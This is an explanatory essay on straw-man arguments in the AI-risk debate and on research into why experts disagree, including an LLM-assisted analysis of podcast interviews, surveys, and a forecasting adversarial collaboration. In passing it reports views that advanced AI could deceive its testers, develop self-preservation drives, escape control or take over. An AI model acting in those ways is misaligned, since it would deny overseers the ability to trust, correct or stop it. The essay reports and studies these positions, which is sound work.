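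A weak man can be accurate, so checking the quotation won't expose it. None of the four is always a fault. A music teacher who tells a student that the violin sounds like a tortured cat exaggerates, but the lesson goes on and the student learns something. In Aikin and Casey's view, a straw man becomes a fallacy when the speaker uses it to end the argument early and make the opponent look not worth listening to.

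Critics have to paraphrase, and no paraphrase is exact. In *When and how do we deal with straw men?*, Lewiński and Oswald (2013) asked where representation ends and misrepresentation begins. They restate their test in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014): could a listener plausibly derive the paraphrase from the speaker's words in their context? If so, the paraphrase stays within the disagreement space and is not a straw man, even if a more charitable reading was available. How charitable and precise a critic must be depends on the occasion. A loose paraphrase that would be acceptable at a press briefing might not be in a joint research project or in testimony on a bill.

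### A forecast restated as a wish

In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was asked about this at a press briefing in Paris that June. He said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says and listed what he took Amodei to believe.

| Amodei's position, in the words of Fortune (2025) | Huang's restatement, quoted by Fortune | What changed |
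|---|---|---|
| AI could "wipe out roughly 50% of all entry-level white-collar jobs" | "everyone will lose their jobs" | The forecast grew, and "could" became "will" |
| Lawmakers should "prepare now to protect people's livelihoods" | Anthropic "should be the only company building it" | A recommendation about jobs became a bid for a monopoly |

The first change is a familiar exaggeration, and listeners at a press briefing may have allowed for it. The second fails the test because nothing in a forecast about office jobs commits Amodei to wanting a monopoly. Anthropic does argue that safety-minded companies should be among the leaders in AI, and Huang could have said, unkindly but plausibly, that it wants to be in front, but "only" goes further than that. If Huang suspected that Amodei was overstating the danger to win favorable rules, he could have said so openly, and people could have looked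 for evidence.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Anthropic replied that it had never claimed that only Anthropic can build safe and powerful AI. Huang, however, had said that Anthropic thinks only it *should* build AI. The best reason for wanting a single builder would be that nobody else could do it safely, but a company might want a monopoly without believing that. Amodei later addressed both claims in an interview that Fortune covered in August, calling it an "outrageous lie" that he thinks he alone can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry.

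In the same interview Amodei said he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, and he explained how his father's death had made him impatient for AI's benefits. Calling him a doomer makes the same swap, because it treats a prediction of harm as a gloomy temperament or a wish to stop progress. The accusation was about his motives, so his answer was too, and it didn't help anyone estimate how many office jobs would survive. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports the linguist Louis de Saussure's point that a straw man can put its target on the defensive, so that they spend their time justifying what they said instead of giving reasons for it. Huang did also dispute the forecast itself, while allowing that AI would have some effect on employees, so the swap did not entirely replace the factual argument.

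The reverse straw man replaces a value judgment with a forecast. Suppose a critic sums up the *Statement on Superintelligence* as "they think superintelligence will kill us" and then gives good reasons to expect that it won't. Those reasons would not answer the statement's demand for public buy-in, which doesn't depend on that forecast.

### When worried people misstate their critics

In 2016 a panel of researchers wrote in the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence that, unlike in the movies, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, took this sentence to mean that "human-level or superhuman AI is impossible". He compared the panel's members to cancer biologists announcing that they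 had always known there would never be a cure.

Russell's restatement drops "probably" and adds human-level machines, which the panel's sentence didn't mention. He could fairly infer that people who doubt superhuman robots also doubt superhuman AI. But the other changes turn a guess about the superhuman robots in films into a flat denial that the field could reach its own goal, which is much easier to ridicule. Russell did print the panel's sentence just before his paraphrase, so readers can easily compare the two.

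A position can also be misrepresented by people who cite it as support rather than attack it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It began by stating that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The first source it cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender and Gebru protested, because the letter used their paper to support an empirical assumption that they reject. The paper was about harms such as bias and environmental damage, and it warned readers against mistaking fluent text for understanding.

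Oswald and Lewiński define a straw man by its form, misrepresentation, and its function, refutation. The letter misrepresented the work it cited but did not try to refute it, so it contained no straw man. That may have made the letter more misleading, since readers who see a friendly citation have little reason to suspect a dispute.

### Judging a camp by its weakest member

In a March 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". That June, Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the "true believers" in killer AI were arguing for restrictions ranging from a ban on development to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war", and that their position was "already calling for physical violence".

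This argument contains both a straw man and a weak man. The straw man is the claim that Yudkowsky argued for nuclear war. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, which is alarming but different. The weak man is treating his view as that of everyone who fears AI. An objection to airstrikes does not apply to Bengio and Hinton's proposal for licensing. People worried about AI can do the same to their opponents by quoting the early effective accelerationists, who looked forward to non-biological successors, as if every investor who dislikes regulation agreed with them.

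A critic can list a single opponent's arguments and see which is weakest, but a camp with thousands of members has arguments of every quality, and nobody has the authority to say which ones are official. If 1% of a camp's 10,000 members hold an absurd view, a critic could quote a different one of them every four days for a year. All of the quotations would be accurate, and readers would still get a false idea of the camp. Bloggers call this nut-picking. Correcting it requires counting how many people hold the view, which nobody has done for most views about AI risk.

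Counting how many people hold a view wouldn't settle the matter either, since a rare view can be very influential. Aikin and Casey allow critics to attack a weak argument that has many adherents, provided they don't present it as the best the other side can do. The same reasoning applies to a weak argument that powerful people believe. If a minister has adopted a bad argument, a critic should refute it even if every specialist has a better one. Yudkowsky's proposal is a legitimate target because MIRI is asking governments for a treaty that enforces a shutdown, and its supporters ought to explain how governments would enforce it against a country that refused. A fair critic names Yudkowsky or MIRI, explains why the proposal matters, and discusses Bengio and Hinton separately.

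The charge of attacking a hollow man is easier to judge, because one real person who holds the view is enough to refute it. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen complains, "We are told to be angry, bitter, and resentful about technology." He doesn't say by whom, and although many people say that technology destroys jobs or harms children, it is hard to think of anyone who recommends resentment. The Straits Times reported that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control". They did not name Anthropic, but the view they opposed was real, since Mills had found people who think a handover would be good. Leaving opponents unnamed can be a courtesy or a convention, and is a fault only when no such opponents exist.

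### False accusations

"That's a straw man" is an empirical claim about what somebody said, and it can be wrong. The speaker may have made the remark, regretted it and then denied it. The critic may be responding to a view that the speaker never stated but that follows from what they did say. Someone defending the speaker may also have replaced the original claim with a better one without saying so.

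Aikin and Casey describe a case of this last kind. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's refusal to raise taxes fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised them. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had done so. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes were lower overall when Reagan left office, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim about overall taxes was much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, so this iron man of Cantor's position was also a straw man of Stahl's.

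The same could happen to Huang's remark. A defender might say Huang meant that strict rules would leave very few companies able to build advanced AI. That is a better claim than the one he made, and people should discuss it. But if the defender presents it as what Huang said, Anthropic appears to have denied something nobody alleged, and the defender can accuse the company of attacking a straw man. Swoboda and colleagues avoided this problem by not attributing their numbered version of the distraction argument to any one critic.

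Amodei's complaint about Axios was partly justified. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that no one who had "carefully read my writing or my interviews" could reasonably attribute the view to him. He is right about the phrase "surrendering human free will". But given his earlier remark about decisions where lives or safety are at stake, a critic could fairly attribute to him the weaker view that humans should give up some decisions.

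### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested straw men in arguments about politics, charity and everyday life. None of these experiments concerned AI. In 2009 George Bizer and colleagues asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office, one of whom used a straw man in some versions of the experiment. As Younis summarizes it, the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. People who like to make up their minds quickly were also more susceptible. Both results suggest that straw men work on listeners who aren't paying close attention, which would include many people who follow the AI debate through headlines.

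*What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments on how a straw man's wording and target affect whether people accept it. Participants found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted an argument than when it distorted the standpoint itself, and less acceptable when the speaker introduced the distorted words with *puisque*, a French word for "since" that attributes what follows to the other person. They also accepted distortions of explicit statements more readily than distortions of implied ones. If someone says that having a child brings heavy costs, "financial ruin" stays close to the original words, while "so it's only about the money" attacks something the speaker left unsaid. By this finding, audiences should accept "everyone will lose their jobs" more readily than the claim about a monopoly.

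Younis ran three preregistered experiments, each with 200 people. Participants read six exchanges in which one speaker gave two arguments for donating to a charity and a second speaker argued for another charity. The second speaker either restated the first speaker's position accurately, misrepresented it, or didn't restate it, and then gave the same argument in each case. The table shows the average differences on seven-point scales. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

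| Outcome | Misrepresentation compared with accurate restatement | Misrepresentation compared with no restatement | Accurate restatement compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker | −0.39* | −0.35* | +0.04 |
| Reasonableness of the reply | −0.74* | −0.67* | +0.07 |
| Agreement with the speaker | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.17 |
| Willingness to choose the speaker's charity | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

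Misrepresentation made participants trust the speaker somewhat less and find the reply less reasonable, but it didn't change their minds about the charities. Younis had predicted that it would make the speaker less persuasive. Perhaps participants judged the charities by the supporting argument, which never changed, and judged the speaker separately. That would be a sensible way to read a debate, but it would also mean a debater who cares only about the next vote loses little by distorting an opponent's position. The studies did not measure whether lost trust makes the speaker's later arguments less effective.

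People may be less even-handed about politics. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, had 20 left-leaning participants rate arguments about subjects such as immigration on a ten-point scale. Straw men scored 0.85 points lower than fair replies, while replies from the participants' own side scored 3.66 points higher than replies from the other side. Left-wing straw men averaged 6.0 and fair right-wing replies only 3.1. Participants who were asked to explain their ratings pointed out the distortion less than half of the time, with no significant difference between left-wing and right-wing straw men. The sample was tiny, and the straw men and fair replies were different arguments, so the 0.85-point gap may partly reflect differences in their quality. The preference for one's own side is far too large to explain that way.

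*Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) found that participants easily recognized that someone using a straw man disagreed with the target. An audience can therefore recognize who disagrees with whom but miss that the two are no longer discussing the same claim.

### Rapoport's rule

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport recommended in 1960 that debaters state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction before attacking it. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized a version in which a critic restates the view so well that its holder would be glad to have put it that way, lists points of agreement, mentions anything learned from the other side, and only then objects. People often confuse this with "steelmanning", but Rapoport's rule asks for a fair and clear restatement, which doesn't make a bad argument better.

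Rapoport and Dennett expected opponents who felt understood to be easier to persuade. Younis's experiments found no clear advantage for accurate restatement over going straight to one's own argument, but they were a weak test of the rule. The participants were bystanders, while the rule is mainly about the effect on the person being restated. The second speaker also never tried to refute the arguments after restating them, and earlier research suggests that speakers gain credibility by raising opposing arguments and answering them. In a pretest, 81 people rated the accuracy of the "accurate" restatements at only 4.88 out of 7, not far above the midpoint. And the 0.17-point gain in agreement has a standard error of 0.11, so a real gain of as much as 0.4 points remains possible. There is good evidence that misrepresenting people reduces trust, but it is still unclear whether restating them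 well increases it.

The rule also helps keep different kinds of claim apart in arguments about AI. Huang might have said to Amodei, "You expect AI to eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. You think that would be bad. You want lawmakers to prepare for it." Amodei could have corrected any of the three sentences, and if Huang had also attributed to him a wish for a monopoly, the addition would have been easy to spot.

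An opponent may approve a summary of their view that is inaccurate. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that people can fall for straw men of their own views when they lack the words for their reasons or have forgotten them. In one of her examples, set in the early 1970s, Susan leaves her job because of what people would later call sexual harassment. She can't explain it clearly, and her father takes her to mean that she had annoying colleagues. Susan accepts his version, agrees that it is a poor reason to quit, and begs for her job back. Someone uneasy about AI because nobody asked their permission could make the same mistake. If asked whether they fear that the machines will be cruel, they might say yes because that fear is widely known, and then feel obliged to drop their objection once an engineer shows that the machines will be kind.

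## What recorded interviews show about the sources of disagreement

A researcher can compare people's arguments to look for the source of their disagreement, even if they can't say what it is themselves. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who interviews researchers, executives and public figures, usually for two to three hours. They posted the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 revision covers episodes 1 to 493 and 1,943 conclusions that guests drew about AI's risks and effects. Its main finding is that guests who disagree about extinction or jobs mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, and less often about values.

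### From interviews to premises

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as the end of a chain of premises, which they sort into five types. Three are empirical. Factual premises are about what is or was the case, forecasts are about what will happen, and causal premises are about what leads to what. The other two are definitional premises, which fix the meaning of a term, and evaluative premises, which judge something good or bad. Prescriptive claims have no separate type, so a judgment that some action would be wrong counts as evaluative.

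With hundreds of long interviews to read, they gave most of the work to language models:

1. The models summarize what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. They extract each conclusion and its premises. If a conclusion wouldn't follow from what the guest said, they supply the missing premise and mark it as unstated.
3. They sort the conclusions by topic and label each one optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
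4. They pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one and check whether the two really conflict.
5. They list each point of conflict, or *divergence*, and decide which ones depend on others.

A disagreement is a *root* if it doesn't depend on any other disagreement, and *derivative* if it does. Suppose A thinks building advanced AI is reckless because nobody can control it, while B thinks building it is admirable because engineers can control it. Their disagreement about whether to admire the builders is derivative, because it would disappear if they agreed about control. But if B would admire the builders even if the AI escaped control, that disagreement is a separate root.

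Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic worked separately, and a model from OpenAI compared their answers and produced the final one. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing the models had made up. Both accepted 196 of them without reservation.

### Where the arguments part

Truong and colleagues applied the last two steps to three debates: whether AI threatens human existence, what it will do to jobs, and what it will do to human relationships. The table shows the average makeup of the roots. The baseline in parentheses is each type's share of all the premises in the two arguments. If conflicts fell on premises at random, the two figures would be about equal.

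| | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that really conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Causal roots | 40.1% (28.7%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast roots | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual roots | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Definitional roots | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |
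| Evaluative roots | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |

Most pairs of optimists and pessimists about jobs or relationships don't contradict each other. One guest says that companion robots ease old people's loneliness, and another warns that companies will exploit people's attachment to chatbots. Both could be right, but on a television panel they would look like opponents, and a viewer would probably try to decide which one had won.

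In the extinction debate, empirical claims make up 85% of the roots. The evaluative share of roots is 5.4 percentage points below the baseline (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 7.9 points). When derivative divergences are included, the evaluative share rises to 16.1%, almost exactly the baseline. So guests clash over values about as often as one would expect from how much they talk about them, but those clashes more often follow from an earlier disagreement about what AI is or will do.

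The share of pairs with a conflict of values at the root could be higher than the 11.1% average. The extinction pairs have about 2.6 divergences each, and many have more than one root. If an evaluative root typically shares its pair with one other root, about 22% of the pairs contain an evaluative root.

Guests make more value judgments when they discuss relationships, so although that debate looks more evaluative, the excess over the baseline is only 4 points. The conflicting pairs come from just 34 optimistic and 25 pessimistic conclusions, which leaves an interval from 9 points below the baseline to 17 above, so the study doesn't establish whether values are over-represented there. Even the 9,182 extinction pairs come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and one unusual argument can appear in a hundred pairs. Truong and colleagues allow for this by calculating their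 intervals from the conclusions rather than the pairs.

### Three pairs of guests

Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio disagree about jobs. Their disagreement has four roots, two causal and two evaluative, so it is counted in the average as 50% causal and 50% evaluative. Better labor statistics might resolve the causal half. A typical causal question in this debate is whether AI will create enough new work to replace what it destroys, as earlier technologies did. A typical evaluative question is whether freedom from work is a gain or a loss of identity and purpose, and people who agree about every job lost can still answer it differently. The average disagreement about jobs was much less evaluative than this one, which shows that a single pair can differ a lot from the average.

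Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, disagree sharply about the risk of human extinction from AI. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun has put it below 1%. In podcast interviews, LeCun argued that machines will improve gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers made jet engines safe through decades of small improvements. Yampolskiy argued that one failure of a superintelligence could be irreversible and that no test can prove a system isn't deceiving its testers.

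In the first version of the study, the models attributed all this to one underlying disagreement. LeCun holds that engineers can control AI's behavior through design, and Yampolskiy that controlling superintelligence is "fundamentally impossible". The models classified this conflict as factual. It could equally be a forecast, since no superintelligence exists yet, but it is empirical either way. LeCun's comparison with jet engines also helps identify what evidence would matter. Engineers learned from engines that failed, so the comparison fails if the first serious failure of a superintelligence leaves nobody to learn from it.

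Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion chatbot Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about relationships, and all their differences are evaluative. Kuyda cites a finding that 80% of conversations make users feel better. Huberman objects to replacing human company with a machine, however good users feel. He doesn't dispute the figure, and raising it to 95% would not answer his objection. Some of the dispute may still be about the meaning of "genuine", because Kuyda says a chatbot can offer genuine connection. If she means only that users feel understood, Huberman could agree with her and still object to replacing human company.

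### Whether unstated values could change the result

Guests in the revised study left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated. The models filled them in, but could only supply values that would make the arguments coherent. In the study's first version, they attributed five unstated evaluations to Yampolskiy, including that the destruction of humanity is bad, and none to LeCun. The omission is harmless here because LeCun presumably agrees that it would be bad. But if a guest who secretly wanted machines to replace humanity had made LeCun's argument, the models could not have detected that preference.

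Truong and colleagues reply that speakers probably leave a value unstated because they consider it uncontroversial or self-evident. They claim only to describe the reasons people give, and they assume that guests try to be coherent, not that they are sincere. Kuyda and Huberman's pair shows that the method can find a conflict of values when speakers voice one. Truong and colleagues also cite outside support from an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. This is a fair defense of the study as an account of public argument, but a weaker defense of it as an account of what motivates people, since a value can seem self-evident to the person who holds it and outrageous to someone else.

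The models may also be biased toward the main finding. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that, in earlier research by Koçak, Puranam and a colleague, language models identified the source of conflicts in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed conflicts to differences in causal beliefs too often. The human check of 200 arguments covered the extraction of premises. For the later steps, the reported reliability figures measure whether the models agree with one another, and models can share a bias. In the extinction debate, the two models that worked separately found the same conflict 74% of the time and, when they did, agreed on its type 85% of the time. That disagreement about types could easily move the evaluative share by a few points, and the gap being measured is only 5.4 points.

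The first version of the study covered episodes up to April 2025, so the two versions share most of their interviews. Comparing them therefore gives a better idea of how much the procedure matters.

| Extinction debate | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that really conflict | 95.9% | 82.0% |
| Causal roots | 36.9% | 40.1% |
| Forecast roots | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual roots | 18.8% | 19.0% |
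| Definitional roots | 17.3% | 4.0% |
| Evaluative roots | 1.2% | 11.1% |

The evaluative share of roots grew ninefold in the revision, to 11.1%. In the jobs debate it rose from zero to 6.7%. The share of evaluative premises that guests left unstated fell from more than 90%, across all topics, to 42.5%. Part of the change may come from how roots were counted, because the first version reported only the earliest conflict for each pair and the revision allows several. The 11.1% is not a measurement of how much values matter. But evaluative roots were below the baseline in both versions, and even if their true share were twice the revised figure, more than three-quarters of the roots would not be evaluative.

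### What "optimistic" means

The labels in step 3 mix empirical and evaluative claims. A guest can be optimistic about extinction because he or she thinks it won't happen or thinks it wouldn't be so bad, and the study includes both kinds of optimist. The revised version groups the arguments about extinction under five questions.

| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments |
|---|---|---|
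| How quickly could AI become powerful enough to be decisive? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control of it? | 29 | 35 |
| Does the danger come from people misusing AI or from AI acting by itself? | 12 | 16 |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |

The guests' values show in their answers to the fourth question. Four guests counted as optimists because they thought machines could carry life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died out. Two others counted as pessimists because they expected machines, but not humans, to survive over cosmic timescales. The two groups make nearly the same forecast but feel differently about it. Another guest counted as an optimist for arguing that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, since the AI would probably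 have some higher purpose. No evidence about AI safety would resolve this guest's disagreement with Yampolskiy.

The last question is also partly about values, but often of a different kind. The chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom disagree about whether anyone can validly assign a probability to AI doom. The study records this as an evaluative divergence, though it concerns standards of evidence rather than the value of human survival. A few such cases make little difference among more than 19,000 divergences, but they mean that "evaluative" in this study covers more than disagreement about which futures would be good.

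### Conclusions about risk and conclusions about policy

A more serious limit comes from how the study pairs guests. It sorts them by whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about a risk, so each pair already disagrees about the risk, and it is not very surprising that their disagreement turns out to be largely empirical. Suppose two guests both put extinction at 5% but judge the loss so differently that their action thresholds for a pause are 1% and 10%. The first would advise a pause and the second would advise against it. The models would probably label both of them pessimists, and the study would never compare them.

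The finding therefore applies to arguments about what AI will do. These interviews can't show whether people who disagree about a pause, a ban or a licensing system are divided mainly by their forecasts. Someone could use the same method to find out by sorting the guests according to the policy they supported.

Fridman's guests are also an unusual group. In the first version, 88% of the speakers were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk. Few were officials or policy experts. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't random but argue that these guests influence many other people. That is a good reason to study them, but someone who has lost a job or been misjudged by a hiring program might put values such as fairness much closer to the root of the disagreement. Most of the guests also weren't talking to each other,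 but the study shows where their arguments would conflict, which most live debates fail to do.

A largely empirical disagreement can still last a long time. In the first version, Truong and colleagues sorted the causal roots about extinction into 63 questions. They thought that experiments or simulations could address a few of these, such as what regulation would do. Many others depended on whether people design AI or it emerges from a process nobody fully controls, and the researchers expected evidence to contribute little to the deepest of these. In the jobs debate, 70% of the causal roots were about whether history is a reliable guide. Employment figures will bear on that question, but only over many years.

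### What experts answer in surveys

Survey researchers can ask everyone the same questions, which podcast hosts do not do. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

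These are mostly empirical beliefs, and they went together with views about policy. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. But views on whether some AI systems might deserve moral concern for their own sake had little connection with the rest. Overall, 57% agreed that some might, with similar support among academics and people in industry.

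This fits the podcast study, but Field didn't ask how bad extinction would be or how much risk would be worth taking for faster progress, so the answers could reveal little about differences in values. Some of the statements also combine an empirical claim with an evaluative one. Someone can reject "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" because they think AGI is near, or because they think even a distant danger deserves attention. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. They probably think that other people exaggerate a danger that is still worth some work.

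Field suggests that much skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also had participants answer again after reading a randomly assigned short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely moved, and the differences between the passages weren't statistically significant, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what a thorough course might do. Only about one in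 ten of the people Field emailed took part, and the survey predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so its forecasts are out of date even if the two clusters remain.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually become developers in their own right. Their forecasts diverged after that point, with academics more doubtful than company researchers that progress would become explosive. Researchers who shared the same worry and similar expectations for the next few years still disagreed about the causal question of whether AI that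 improves AI would speed up without limit or run into obstacles.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar pattern in judgments of severity. Middle estimates of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They also disagreed about who is most vulnerable to each risk, which the paper describes as a largely empirical question that better evidence could in principle resolve. The survey did not cover whether measures against each risk would work, so experts who rated a risk equally severe could still disagree about what to do.

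## What happened when opposing forecasters worked together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree carry out a study together and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran one on AI risk in 2023. Its 22 participants worked from a precise definition for eight weeks and learned to state each other's arguments, but they disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

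### How the method works

Psychologists usually credit Daniel Kahneman with the name "adversarial collaboration". He disliked the usual exchange in journals, where one scholar publishes a critique, another replies, and neither concedes anything. In a talk on the method, Clark (2022) cited several studies in which scientists' prior beliefs and politics affected how they judged others' research.

An early adversarial collaboration took place in the 1980s, before the term existed. The psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham kept getting opposite results on whether people work harder toward goals they helped to set. They designed experiments together, with a mutual friend, Edwin Locke, as mediator, and traced most of the difference to the instructions. Erez's experimenters had assigned goals curtly, while Latham's had given reasons for them.

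Procedures vary, but the rules are usually something like this:

1. Each side describes the other's view fairly.
2. Before anyone collects data, both sides agree what results would move each of them toward the other.
3. A neutral arbiter settles disputes about the design and keeps the work going.
4. The two sides publish together, whichever of them the results favor.

The first rule resembles Rapoport's. The second requires each side to name an empirical claim that could prove false, and someone who can't name one may discover that the dispute was never about evidence. People can follow all four rules and still disagree. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig agreed on tests of a common error in reasoning about probability and published the results in 2001 with Barbara Mellers, their arbiter, but they interpreted the findings differently.

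### The 2022 tournament

The institute first brought the two sides together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

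The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. The two groups nonetheless often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

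Some readers blamed the format. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant reported that the teams became less active as the tournament went on. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

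### Eight weeks on one question

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and Rosenberg's team expected them to forecast more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of the concerned participants.

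The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, narrowly defined as extinction or a near-permanent collapse. From April 1 to May 31, 2023, the participants argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. In each call, two people from opposite groups summarized each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds about the main question. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

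| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Arguments probably caused even less of this movement than the table suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

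The individual explanations also show that forecasters had to work out what even a precise definition covered. One skeptic raised a forecast after noticing that a collapse counted as well as extinction, then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after calculating that such a collapse would mean the death of about 85% of people. A concerned participant went from 65% to 55%, partly by giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without promptly killing everyone. The definition didn't cover that outcome, so this participant may have been as worried as before.

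The institute published its report in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The report covers four possible explanations for the disagreement.

### Whether they understood each other

Misunderstanding alone probably doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed nearly the same arguments to them. Skeptics also described the concerned position much as its holders did, and both groups listed fast progress, the difficulty of controlling AI's goals, and commercial pressure.

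Skeptics were much more likely than concerned forecasters to list, among the best arguments for concern, that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous scenarios even when they are unlikely. This is a reason to take precautions, but not to raise a forecast. Some skeptics may have mistaken a concession about policy for one about the risk.

Rapoport's rule requires asking participants whether the other side has understood them, but the researchers judged for themselves how well the summaries matched. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group, but a few people complained that the others had misunderstood them or had their facts wrong. A person can also repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. The report calls its evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong"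 in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

The groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the median skeptic put it at 1%.

### What a crux is worth

A second possible explanation is that the groups expected different things in the next few years. If so, learning what happens by 2030 should reduce their disagreement. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. For every question, they gave the probability of the event and their forecast of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the forecast this implied if it didn't.

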